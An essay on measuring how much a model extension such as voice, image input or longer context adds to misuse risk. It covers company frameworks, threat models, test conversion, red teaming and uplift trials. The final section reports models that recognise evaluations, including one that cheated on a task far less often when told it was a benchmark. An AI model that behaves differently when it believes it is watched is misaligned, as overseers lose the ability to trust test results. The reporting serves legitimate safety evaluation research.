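Downloadable models can also change after the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards, which further training can weaken. The framework recommends explicit triggers for evaluating such changes, because a comparison made at release can't show how much harm will follow.

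### Small increases that add up

A company can pass every comparison with its previous release and still end up with a much more dangerous product. Suppose it accepts any release that is at most 15% riskier than the one before, and then makes five releases that each add 10%. If the risk at the start is *R*₀, the risk after the fifth release is

*R*₅ = *R*₀ × 1.10⁵ ≈ 1.61 × *R*₀

The risk is now 61% higher than at the start, although no release came close to the 15% limit. If each release had raised the risk by the full 15%, it would have doubled.

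Competition makes this harder to notice. Two companies could take turns releasing products, each 10% riskier than the other's latest. After five releases, the most dangerous product on the market would again be 61% riskier than at the start, but each company could truthfully say that its product was only slightly riskier than one already on sale. Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that a series of open model releases could bring the frontier to "High" or "Critical" without any clear jump, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk too.

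One remedy is a fixed baseline, which means comparing every release with the same starting point. The first release then passes at 10% and the second fails at 21%. This also works for companies that take turns, provided they all use the same starting point. The Frontier Model Forum says fixed standards provide consistency, but warns that they could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated, because once ordinary tools have passed the limit, every new release fails, including harmless ones. The company will then want to choose a later starting point, which would exclude the earlier increases.

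A cumulative budget is more flexible. The company might allow itself a total increase of 30% in a year and use most of it on one very useful feature. Increases compound, so two releases that each add 10% would take the total to 21%, and a third would exceed the budget at 33%. But the company would have to express the risks of a cloned voice and a longer context window in the same units, and few of the necessary numbers exist. A budget for one company also doesn't limit the increases that its competitors add.

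In a periodic full review, the company assesses the risk of everything it offers at set intervals, without subtracting the risk that others already pose. Anthropic's Risk Reports work roughly like this for catastrophic harm. For each threat model, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has also promised to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. The drawback is that a review may come too late. A review after the fifth release could reveal the whole 61%, but by then customers would depend on the features, and withdrawing them would be harder than never releasing them.

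For most extensions, a company could reasonably make two comparisons before release, one with what attackers can get today and one with what they could get on a fixed date, and assess the combined risk of all its extensions in the periodic review. If the two comparisons give different results, as they do for the cloned voice, the company learns that most of the danger comes from tools that are already available, but it still has to decide whether to add to that danger.

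### When a competitor has already released something similar

A competitor's release raises the baseline, and a company may then argue that its own safeguards no longer achieve much. OpenAI's framework allows for this if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

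- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the rule meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

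The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as the situation gets worse, because another source of dangerous help adds little risk when such help is already freely available. The condition on relative protection limits how much OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 55% and still be more protective than the rival.

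A competitor's release can also influence OpenAI's decision without this rule. The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so an outsider might not learn how much that baseline affected the decision.

Because OpenAI does not track fraud, it could cite a rival's voice-cloning product when deciding what to release, without having to meet the three conditions.

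Anthropic has no equivalent rule for lowering a safeguard. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic now considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

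An appendix to the policy covers competitors, mainly in relation to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their overall protection, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

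The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company feels the most pressure. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz read the policy as a statement that Anthropic will keep pace with competitors even when a release is unsafe, and complained that Anthropic would not let a failure to match competitors' safety delay it. Under the current version, that complaint holds when a competitor has a single better safeguard, but not when all the relevant competitors have strong protection.

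These provisions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about such constraints to promises that a company would not keep. But it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the baseline would rise again, and each company's marginal contribution would look smaller.

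The European Code of Practice contains a narrower concession. Signatories must protect their most powerful models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers only this security commitment, so the company must still assess the model's other risks and keep its other safeguards.

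Extending a model could end its exemption. Suppose a company's text model is weaker than the best downloadable one, and the company then teaches it to copy voices better than any downloadable model can. A thief would then have a reason to steal it. The exemption compares the models' "capabilities", but it is unclear how it applies to a model that is worse at most tasks and better at one, so the cautious course is to restore the protection before adding the voice copying.

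## Tracing how the extension could lead to more harm

A company may know that its voice-copying tool deceives 20 more people in every 100 than the best available tool does. To estimate how much more money people would lose, it also needs a threat model that covers each step of the crime, from the first call to the theft of the money.

### Building the threat model

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining two approaches. In one, analysts start with a harm, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how a model might enable it. In the other, they start with what the model can do and ask how people might misuse it. For a voice, that means asking which existing crimes depend on talking and what people could do with a talking model.

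The analysts can then work through five steps:

1. Name the actor, the harm and the victim. "Criminals might misuse the voice" is too vague to check. "A gang of ten persuades pensioners to transfer their savings" is specific enough for a bank or a police officer to correct.
2. List everything that has to go right for the actor, including steps that have nothing to do with the model, such as moving the money.
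3. Find the step that now limits the harm. One way is to ask what the gang would do with more of each thing it uses. If its callers are busy all day, extra telephone lines won't bring in any more money, but extra callers will.
4. Ask whether the extension loosens that step. If it improves a different step, it may add very little.
5. Ask what limits the harm next. When one obstacle disappears, the harm grows only until it meets another.

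Experts on a crime can still disagree about the third step. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays. Some thought the hardest part of entering the ransomware business was getting an established group to accept a newcomer as a partner; one group demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. If these experts are right, a model that writes better code will bring in few new criminals. Others thought newcomers could do without a group by reusing old software, though some pointed out that a gang needs a reputation its victims take seriously.

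Google uses threat models to set its capability thresholds. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. Its early-warning tests cover the same scenarios. If nobody at Google had foreseen a path to harm involving speech, the thresholds and the tests would probably both miss it.

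### Which part of the risk changes

For a single scenario, the rough sum for risk given at the start reduces to one product:

harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), cybersecurity analysts have long used a similar formula called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the first term into two estimates, the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can draw new people into a crime and can also speed up those already committing it.

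Each kind of extension tends to act on one term more than on the others:

| Extension | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time voice | Attempts | One person can run many calls at once |
| Voice copying | Chance of success | More victims believe the caller |
| Image input | Chance of success | A request in a picture may pass a filter that reads only typed text |
| New language | Attempts | More criminals can use the model, and they can reach more people |
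| Longer context | Harm per success | The model can keep up a deception for weeks and take more from each victim |
| Computer control | Attempts | The model does work that a person used to do by hand |

The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has *k* steps, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Improving a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can raise the total by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. SaferAI therefore doesn't ask its experts how AI would change steps at or above that level. Improving a step that succeeds 10% of the time could raise the total up to tenfold, so that step deserves much more attention.

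### An invented phone fraud

Ten callers each make 40 calls a day. One call in 100 succeeds, and each victim loses $2,000. All the figures in this example are invented. The gang takes

10 × 40 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $8,000 a day

A phone scam group has enough bank accounts to move 20 payments a day before the banks notice. It gets only four victims a day, so its callers' time limits the harm.

The gang then gets a model that can hold a telephone conversation. It runs the model on 500 lines, each making 40 calls a day. The automated voice is less convincing than a human caller and succeeds only half as often, but at a 0.5% success rate, 20,000 calls still reach 100 people willing to pay. Multiplying the three terms gives $200,000 a day, 25 times the original take.

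But the gang can still move only 20 payments, so the formula needs a limit:

daily take = (victims found or payments the gang can move, whichever is smaller) × loss per victim

With 20 payments of $2,000, the take is $40,000. The voice has increased the harm fivefold, not 25-fold.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares the result with the original $8,000.

| Assumption changed | Victims found | Payments moved | Daily take | Increase |
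|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | $40,000 | 5 times |
| Calls succeed 0.1% of the time | 20 | 20 | $40,000 | 5 times |
| Calls succeed 1% of the time | 200 | 20 | $40,000 | 5 times |
| The gang can move 5 payments | 100 | 5 | $10,000 | 1.25 times |
| The gang can move 60 payments | 100 | 60 | $120,000 | 15 times |
| The gang collects only from richer victims, at $5,000 each | 100 | 20 | $100,000 | 12.5 times |

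The voice could be ten times more persuasive without changing the result. A company that spent months measuring the voice's persuasiveness would learn almost nothing about how much money this gang would steal, but talking to a bank's fraud department might change the estimate a lot.

The limit on payments may not last, however. The gang now has a strong reason to look for more accounts, because each day it finds 80 people who would pay but whose money it cannot collect. It can also choose whom to collect from, as in the table's last row, so the amount stolen can rise even if the number of payments does not. The limit also applies to each gang separately. If automation allowed two more gangs to start up, each with its own accounts, the total would be $120,000 even though none could move more than 20 payments.

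### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use cost to find the steps that hold attackers back. They think the main danger in cybersecurity is that AI could cheaply do what used to take months of work or rare skill. They compare their approach to measuring inflation: Google DeepMind would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

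The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack for the basket. They then asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks, divided into stages, and estimated the working days and expenses that a Google expert of median skill would need for each stage without AI. Where two experts covered the same attack, they compared their reasoning and could revise their figures. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

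Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing software on the victim's machines took only 3%.

These shares show how much an attacker could save. If a model made the preparation free, an attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, so a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1/0.64). If the research became free too, the same budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many. This applies to attackers who could already do everything themselves. For an amateur who could not have prepared the tools at any price, the model's help would make the attack possible in the first place, and estimates for a median Google expert are a poor guide to what amateurs lack.

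Averages over so few cases are also sensitive to outliers. The last stage, in which the attackers pursue their final goal, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 excluding one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

A step can limit the harm even if it takes little effort. In the phone fraud, moving the payments might take the gang an hour a day, well under 10% of its effort, and still limit the take to $40,000. An assessor who uses the 10% rule should therefore also ask which steps the actor cannot repeat more often, however little effort those steps take.

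After finding the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 practice challenges that require the skills involved. Its scores are long out of date, but they showed a gap in testing. Evaluators had focused on exploiting software flaws, where the model solved about 6% of the challenges, and had paid less attention to skills such as avoiding detection, where it solved 40%.

### SaferAI's estimates for each step

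Researchers have often built scenarios and made numerical estimates in separate lines of work, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). SaferAI tries to combine the two. Its method relies on likelihood more than cost, because cost includes time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit.

Murray and colleagues sort possible attacks by actor, target and type, which in cybersecurity gives 560 combinations. SaferAI cut these to nine by dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates and favouring attacks that have been common. The nine range from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each, the researchers estimated a baseline of yearly losses if AI gave criminals no real help. They used figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and had an expert review each baseline.

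SaferAI next had to connect a model's test results to the risk. It used two sets of security exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. It then asked experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete a certain step if a given task were the hardest the model could solve.

SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to answer questions about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The questions covered ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons online and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented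 experts. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values at random from the answers and combined them into a range of possible yearly losses.

The ransomware baseline shows how the limiting step can move. Five technical steps succeed between 50% and 80% of the time, and about 30% of victims then pay. Leaving out steps that nearly always succeed, the chance that an attack ends in a payment is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 0.033

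If a model made all five technical steps certain, the chance would rise to 0.30, about nine times higher, and better technical skill could not raise it further. Some experts doubted that AI would do much to get victims to pay, because payment depends on company policy and the police have professional negotiators. Others thought that a persuasive model might help, particularly in countries where English is not the main language. If so, adding a new voice or language could make victims more likely to pay, which is the one step that better code cannot improve. But neither set of exercises tests persuasion, and many experts found it hard to judge this step from a model's technical results.

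With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. This second cause has nothing to do with crime, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

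They also assumed that criminals have full use of the model. If safeguards improve, they suggest adding another term, the chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards. If an extension only weakens a filter, this may be the only term that changes. Suppose the filter lets through 5% of dangerous typed requests but 50% of spoken ones. Once criminals switch to speech, the risk in that scenario is ten times higher.

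### Scenarios that nobody listed

Engineers developed this way of estimating risk for nuclear plants and aircraft, whose possible failures they could largely list in advance. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that it suits AI poorly without major changes, because a general-purpose model can fail or do harm in far more ways than anyone can list. SaferAI makes this problem worse by preferring attacks that have happened before. Its formulas also don't account for paths the analysts missed. And if nobody has yet committed a particular crime, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

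In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for cybercrime as a whole, but less convincing for a new modality, where unfamiliar harms are likely to appear.

Analysts can add a small probability for paths they haven't thought of, though its size would be a guess. They can also search more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which analysts list a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. They then consider how each could lead to harm through competence or incompetence. Murray and colleagues warn that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The search is easier for an extension because analysts can begin with the aspects it changes.

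### Precise figures with little data behind them

The fivefold increase in the phone fraud depends on an invented limit of 20 payments, so it is not a measurement. Real threat models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Criminals rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so even SaferAI's baselines rely on incomplete data. Google concedes that its own assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

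Some of the errors probably bias the estimates in a known direction. SaferAI's experts estimate average losses, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters in an average, so the totals are probably too low where a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage. SaferAI also left out new defences, which would make its totals too high if defenders adapted quickly.

The best argument for using numbers anyway is that events can prove them wrong. If analysts predict ten times the damage and yearly losses barely move, they have to revise their threat model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad figures. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging,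 but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

A company can also give a range and say what it depends on, which is more honest than "fivefold" and more useful than "significantly". Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that each cover a wide span of probabilities, and record the assumptions behind them. For the phone fraud, a company might write that the voice would multiply the amount the gang steals by between 1.25 and 15, depending mainly on how many payments the gang can move.

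### Experts who disagree

For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of criminals were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If one person's estimates are twice as high as another's on each of four terms, the result is 16 times as high.

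The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some whose answers were far from the group's average gave appropriately wide ranges, but others gave narrow ones. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Discussion between rounds can correct such mistakes, and combining several experts' answers reduces the effect of any one person's bias, but neither helps if the whole group is wrong.

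Murray and colleagues think disagreement over published numbers is useful because it shows exactly where people differ, so analysts can work out which differences matter. If two experts on the phone fraud disagree about whether 0.1% or 1% of calls succeed, they don't need to settle it, because the gang takes $40,000 either way. But if they disagree about whether the gang can move five payments a day or 60, one expects a slight increase and the other a 15-fold one. In that case, the company should ask the banks before it tests the voice again.

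## Measuring what the extension adds

Once a threat model has shown which step limits a harm, the company has to measure whether the extension makes that step easier. Tests for this range from an afternoon of computer time to a months-long study with a large group of paid volunteers.

### The same tasks with and without the extension

The easiest test to run is to give the model the same tasks twice, once with the extension on and once with it off. If nothing else changes, any difference in the scores beyond chance comes from the extension. A computer can run thousands of tasks overnight, and the company can repeat the test after every update.

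The test with the extension off should reflect what users would do without it. Take a model that has just gained image input, and a set of questions about photographs of failed experiments. Most of the questions make no sense without the photographs, so a user without image input would describe the photographs in words. Suppose the model answers 20% of the questions correctly with no photograph, 35% with a novice's description and 45% with the photograph itself. Image input then adds 10 percentage points for that user, while a comparison with no photograph would give 25. The descriptions should come from novices if novices are the threat, because an expert knows which details to mention.

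The company should also run both versions of the test on the same model. If it compares a new model that accepts images with last year's text model, the difference in results will also include the effects of every other change between the two models.

This kind of test doesn't work for tasks that are possible only with the extension, such as imitating a grandson's voice. Those tasks need an outside tool as the baseline. The test also doesn't involve human users, so a model may perfectly answer a question that no novice would think to ask.

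### Reading old tests aloud

Developers have large collections of typed safety tests, and translating them for a new language or turning them into pictures for image input is much quicker than writing new ones. OpenAI converted its tests to speech when it assessed GPT-4o's voice in 2024. Its speech synthesiser, Voice Engine, read the typed prompts aloud, and GPT-4o answered in speech. A program then graded a transcript of each answer by the same rules OpenAI used for typed answers. OpenAI scored only the words, except in tests of the voice itself, such as whether GPT-4o was copying someone's voice.

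GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to 95% of the typed prompts and 93% of the spoken ones. OpenAI concluded that its training against harmful text had carried over well to speech. That is a fair description of the two figures, but the failures rose from 5% to 7%, and the relative rise is

(7 − 5) / 5 = 40%

The published figures are rounded to the nearest point, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%.

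A rise of two percentage points means 20,000 more unsafe answers across a million harmful requests. It helps a determined attacker less, because they can try again. If each attempt is independent, ten typed attempts produce at least one unsafe answer 40% of the time, and ten spoken attempts 52% of the time. After 50 attempts the figures are 92% and 97%, so speaking instead of typing adds little for an attacker who tries that many times.

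### How many prompts the comparison needs

A gap of two points can also arise by chance. To find out how many prompts would settle the matter, a company first chooses two error rates. The usual significance level of 5% means that the test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. A power of 80% means that it detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five. If the typed and spoken prompts are independent samples, the number needed in each is

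*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two unsafe rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With rates of 5% and 7%, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The company would therefore need about 2,200 typed prompts and 2,200 spoken ones. OpenAI's table of results doesn't give the number of prompts. With 500 of each, a test would detect a real rise from 5% to 7% only about one time in four. If the measured rates were 5% and 7%, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 4.9.

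A converted test can use fewer prompts, because each prompt is tested in both typed and spoken form. Suppose 4% of the prompts get an unsafe answer in both forms, 3% only when spoken and 1% only when typed. The totals are again 5% for typed and 7% for spoken, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison needs only about 780 prompts. For this comparison, the company has to keep the result for each prompt, not just the two averages.

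### What the synthetic voice left out

OpenAI described several gaps in its method:

- The synthetic voice did not cover the range of intonation and emotion in real speech.
- The recordings had no background noise and nobody talking over the speaker.
- Equations, code and text that relies on its layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left such items out or rewrote them.
- A transcript of the answer doesn't record sound effects, noises or a sudden change of voice.
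- When GPT-4o made a mistake, the fault could lie with the synthesiser that had read the prompt.

Some of these gaps affected safety. During other testing, OpenAI saw GPT-4o's safeguards weaken with poor audio, noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. It called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. The 93% came from clean recordings, so the figure for a call from a busy street could be lower.

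OpenAI checked one possible gap, the speaker's accent, by repeating some tests with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. It found that GPT-4o's refusals did not vary with the voice.

A company can fill some of the other gaps with little effort, for instance by mixing traffic noise into the recordings or cutting in halfway through an answer. But converted tests can only detect spoken forms of harms that the typed tests already cover, so they won't include a frightened grandmother on the telephone unless a typed test does.

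### Open-ended testing by experts

Companies look for harms that nobody has written a test for by asking people to explore the new feature and try to make it misbehave. This is called red teaming. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who together spoke 45 languages. Ten of them started in March 2024, testing an early version in conversations limited to a single exchange. By the last phase, 65 testers were holding live conversations in the same iPhone app that customers would use. That phase was important because interruptions and delays only show up in live conversation.

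While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed that it very occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A transcript of such an answer looks normal. OpenAI added a detector that ends the conversation if the voice changes. It also turned many of the testers' discoveries into repeatable tests, so the exploration improved the methods that take less work.

A single example proves that a failure can happen, but red teaming is a poor way to measure how often it does. Testers deliberately look for weak points, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Finding nothing doesn't prove much either. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000 and the testers hold 5,000 ordinary conversations, they have a 61% chance of missing it. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would produce the fault about 100 times a day.

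Expert judgment is also unsuited to some questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks recommends experts for judging whether a model can produce or assess ideas for a weapon. It recommends uplift studies, in which people attempt tasks with and without the model, for learning whether the model helps non-experts solve practical problems.

### Randomised trials with people

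In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to groups that differ only in the tools they may use. Motivated or skilled participants are about equally likely to be in each group, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tools.

A trial measures what an extension adds only if the extension is the difference between the groups. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a special version of GPT-4o that never refused. This compared the model with the internet, but it tested only the model's text abilities, so it could not have shown whether speaking to GPT-4o helped novices more than typing. Of the four risks in OpenAI's framework at the time, persuasion was the only one OpenAI also tested by voice.

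### Help with laboratory work, on screen and at the bench

Evidence from biology shows how much the results of an on-screen test can differ from those of a trial with people, and how hard it is to measure the effect of a single feature, in this case image input.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, some of which include images. Each answer must select exactly the correct statements from a list. A blind guess has about a one in 16 chance of being right when there are four statements, and a smaller chance when there are more. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's April 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science.

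Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 60 of the test's questions, along with five other sets of questions, to ten novices without a scientific background. The novices alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet, and had up to an hour and a half for each virology question. Alternating allows each person's performance with AI to be compared with their own performance without it, but results from only ten people may not hold for novices in general.

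Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on harmless versions of the tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

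| Task | Who | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions on screen | Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Virology questions on screen | Experts | about 22% | not tested |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Novices | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells only | Novices | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the on-screen questions, novices with AI did more than five times as well as novices without it, and slightly better than the experts. In the laboratory, five people without AI completed all three core tasks, compared with four people with AI. A company that relied only on the questions would have greatly overestimated how much these models helped novices with laboratory work.

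Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next, whereas experts wrote the test questions in precise technical language. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences. Novices got less out of the models in on-screen tasks, too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using several models scored 27.7%, while o3 alone had scored 43.8% on the full test.

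Neither kind of evidence isolates the effect of image input. The headline scores on the Virology Capabilities Test reflect both a model's knowledge and its ability to interpret images. To separate the two, someone would have to run the same questions once with the images and once with written descriptions of them. Zhang and colleagues varied whether people had access to AI, but did not vary whether the AI could process images.

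In the laboratory trial, everyone in the AI group could upload photographs, and 60% did. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That doesn't show that image input was useless, because participants chose when to send photographs, and those whose cells were dying may have sent the most. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that visual help matters. Hong and colleagues think that demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text.

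A trial of image input would need a group with a text-only model and a group with the same model plus images, and it would need more people than the 153 in the actual trial. Suppose 69% of the text-only group succeed at growing cells, about as many as in the AI group of the actual trial. Detecting a rise to 79% would take about 300 people per group, by the formula used for the spoken prompts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% on all three core tasks would take about 430 per group. The actual trial already required more than 20,000 hours of attendance. Its results, for models from the previous summer, did not appear until February 2026, and it would be unwise to apply them to today's much stronger models.

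### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their main measure. Chance could easily explain the gap between four successes and five, but the models may still have made a difference. People with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

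The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were around 6%. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success.

Partial progress was more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it points more toward a modest benefit than toward none. A company that expects few complete successes would benefit from planning to measure partial progress from the start.

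Releasing a feature unless a test finds a significant difference is a bad rule, because it rewards small tests. The fewer people or prompts a company uses, the less likely it is to find anything. A better rule starts from the smallest increase that would matter:

1. Before the test, the company uses its threat model to decide what increase would change its decision, for example by making it add a safeguard or delay the release.
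2. It writes this figure down and calculates how large the test must be.
3. After the test, it compares the figure with the whole confidence interval. If the interval lies entirely below the figure, the test has ruled out an increase that matters. If it lies entirely above, the increase matters. If the figure falls inside the interval, the test has not settled the question.

The laboratory trial would have been inconclusive if a company had decided in advance that a doubling of novices' success would matter, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62. It would have ruled out a tripling if the company had chosen that threshold instead.

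For the spoken prompts, a company might decide that a rise of two percentage points in unsafe answers would matter. If the true rate is 5% in both forms, the company needs about 1,900 prompts in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large. Ruling out a rise of half a point takes about 30,000, because the number of prompts quadruples each time the rise to be ruled out is halved. A company can test that many prompts when a computer reads and grades them, but it can't test that many people in a laboratory.

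Choosing the figure means judging how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined statistically. The frameworks don't define words such as "significant", so a company that waits for the results before choosing a definition can nearly always find one under which its feature passes. The Frontier Model Forum advises against basing the decision on a single test, which is sensible when one kind of evidence shows a fivefold gain and another shows none.

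### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption that has become much less safe. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

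A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In its own tests, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings and linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of conversations, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

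A with-and-without test can help answer that. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

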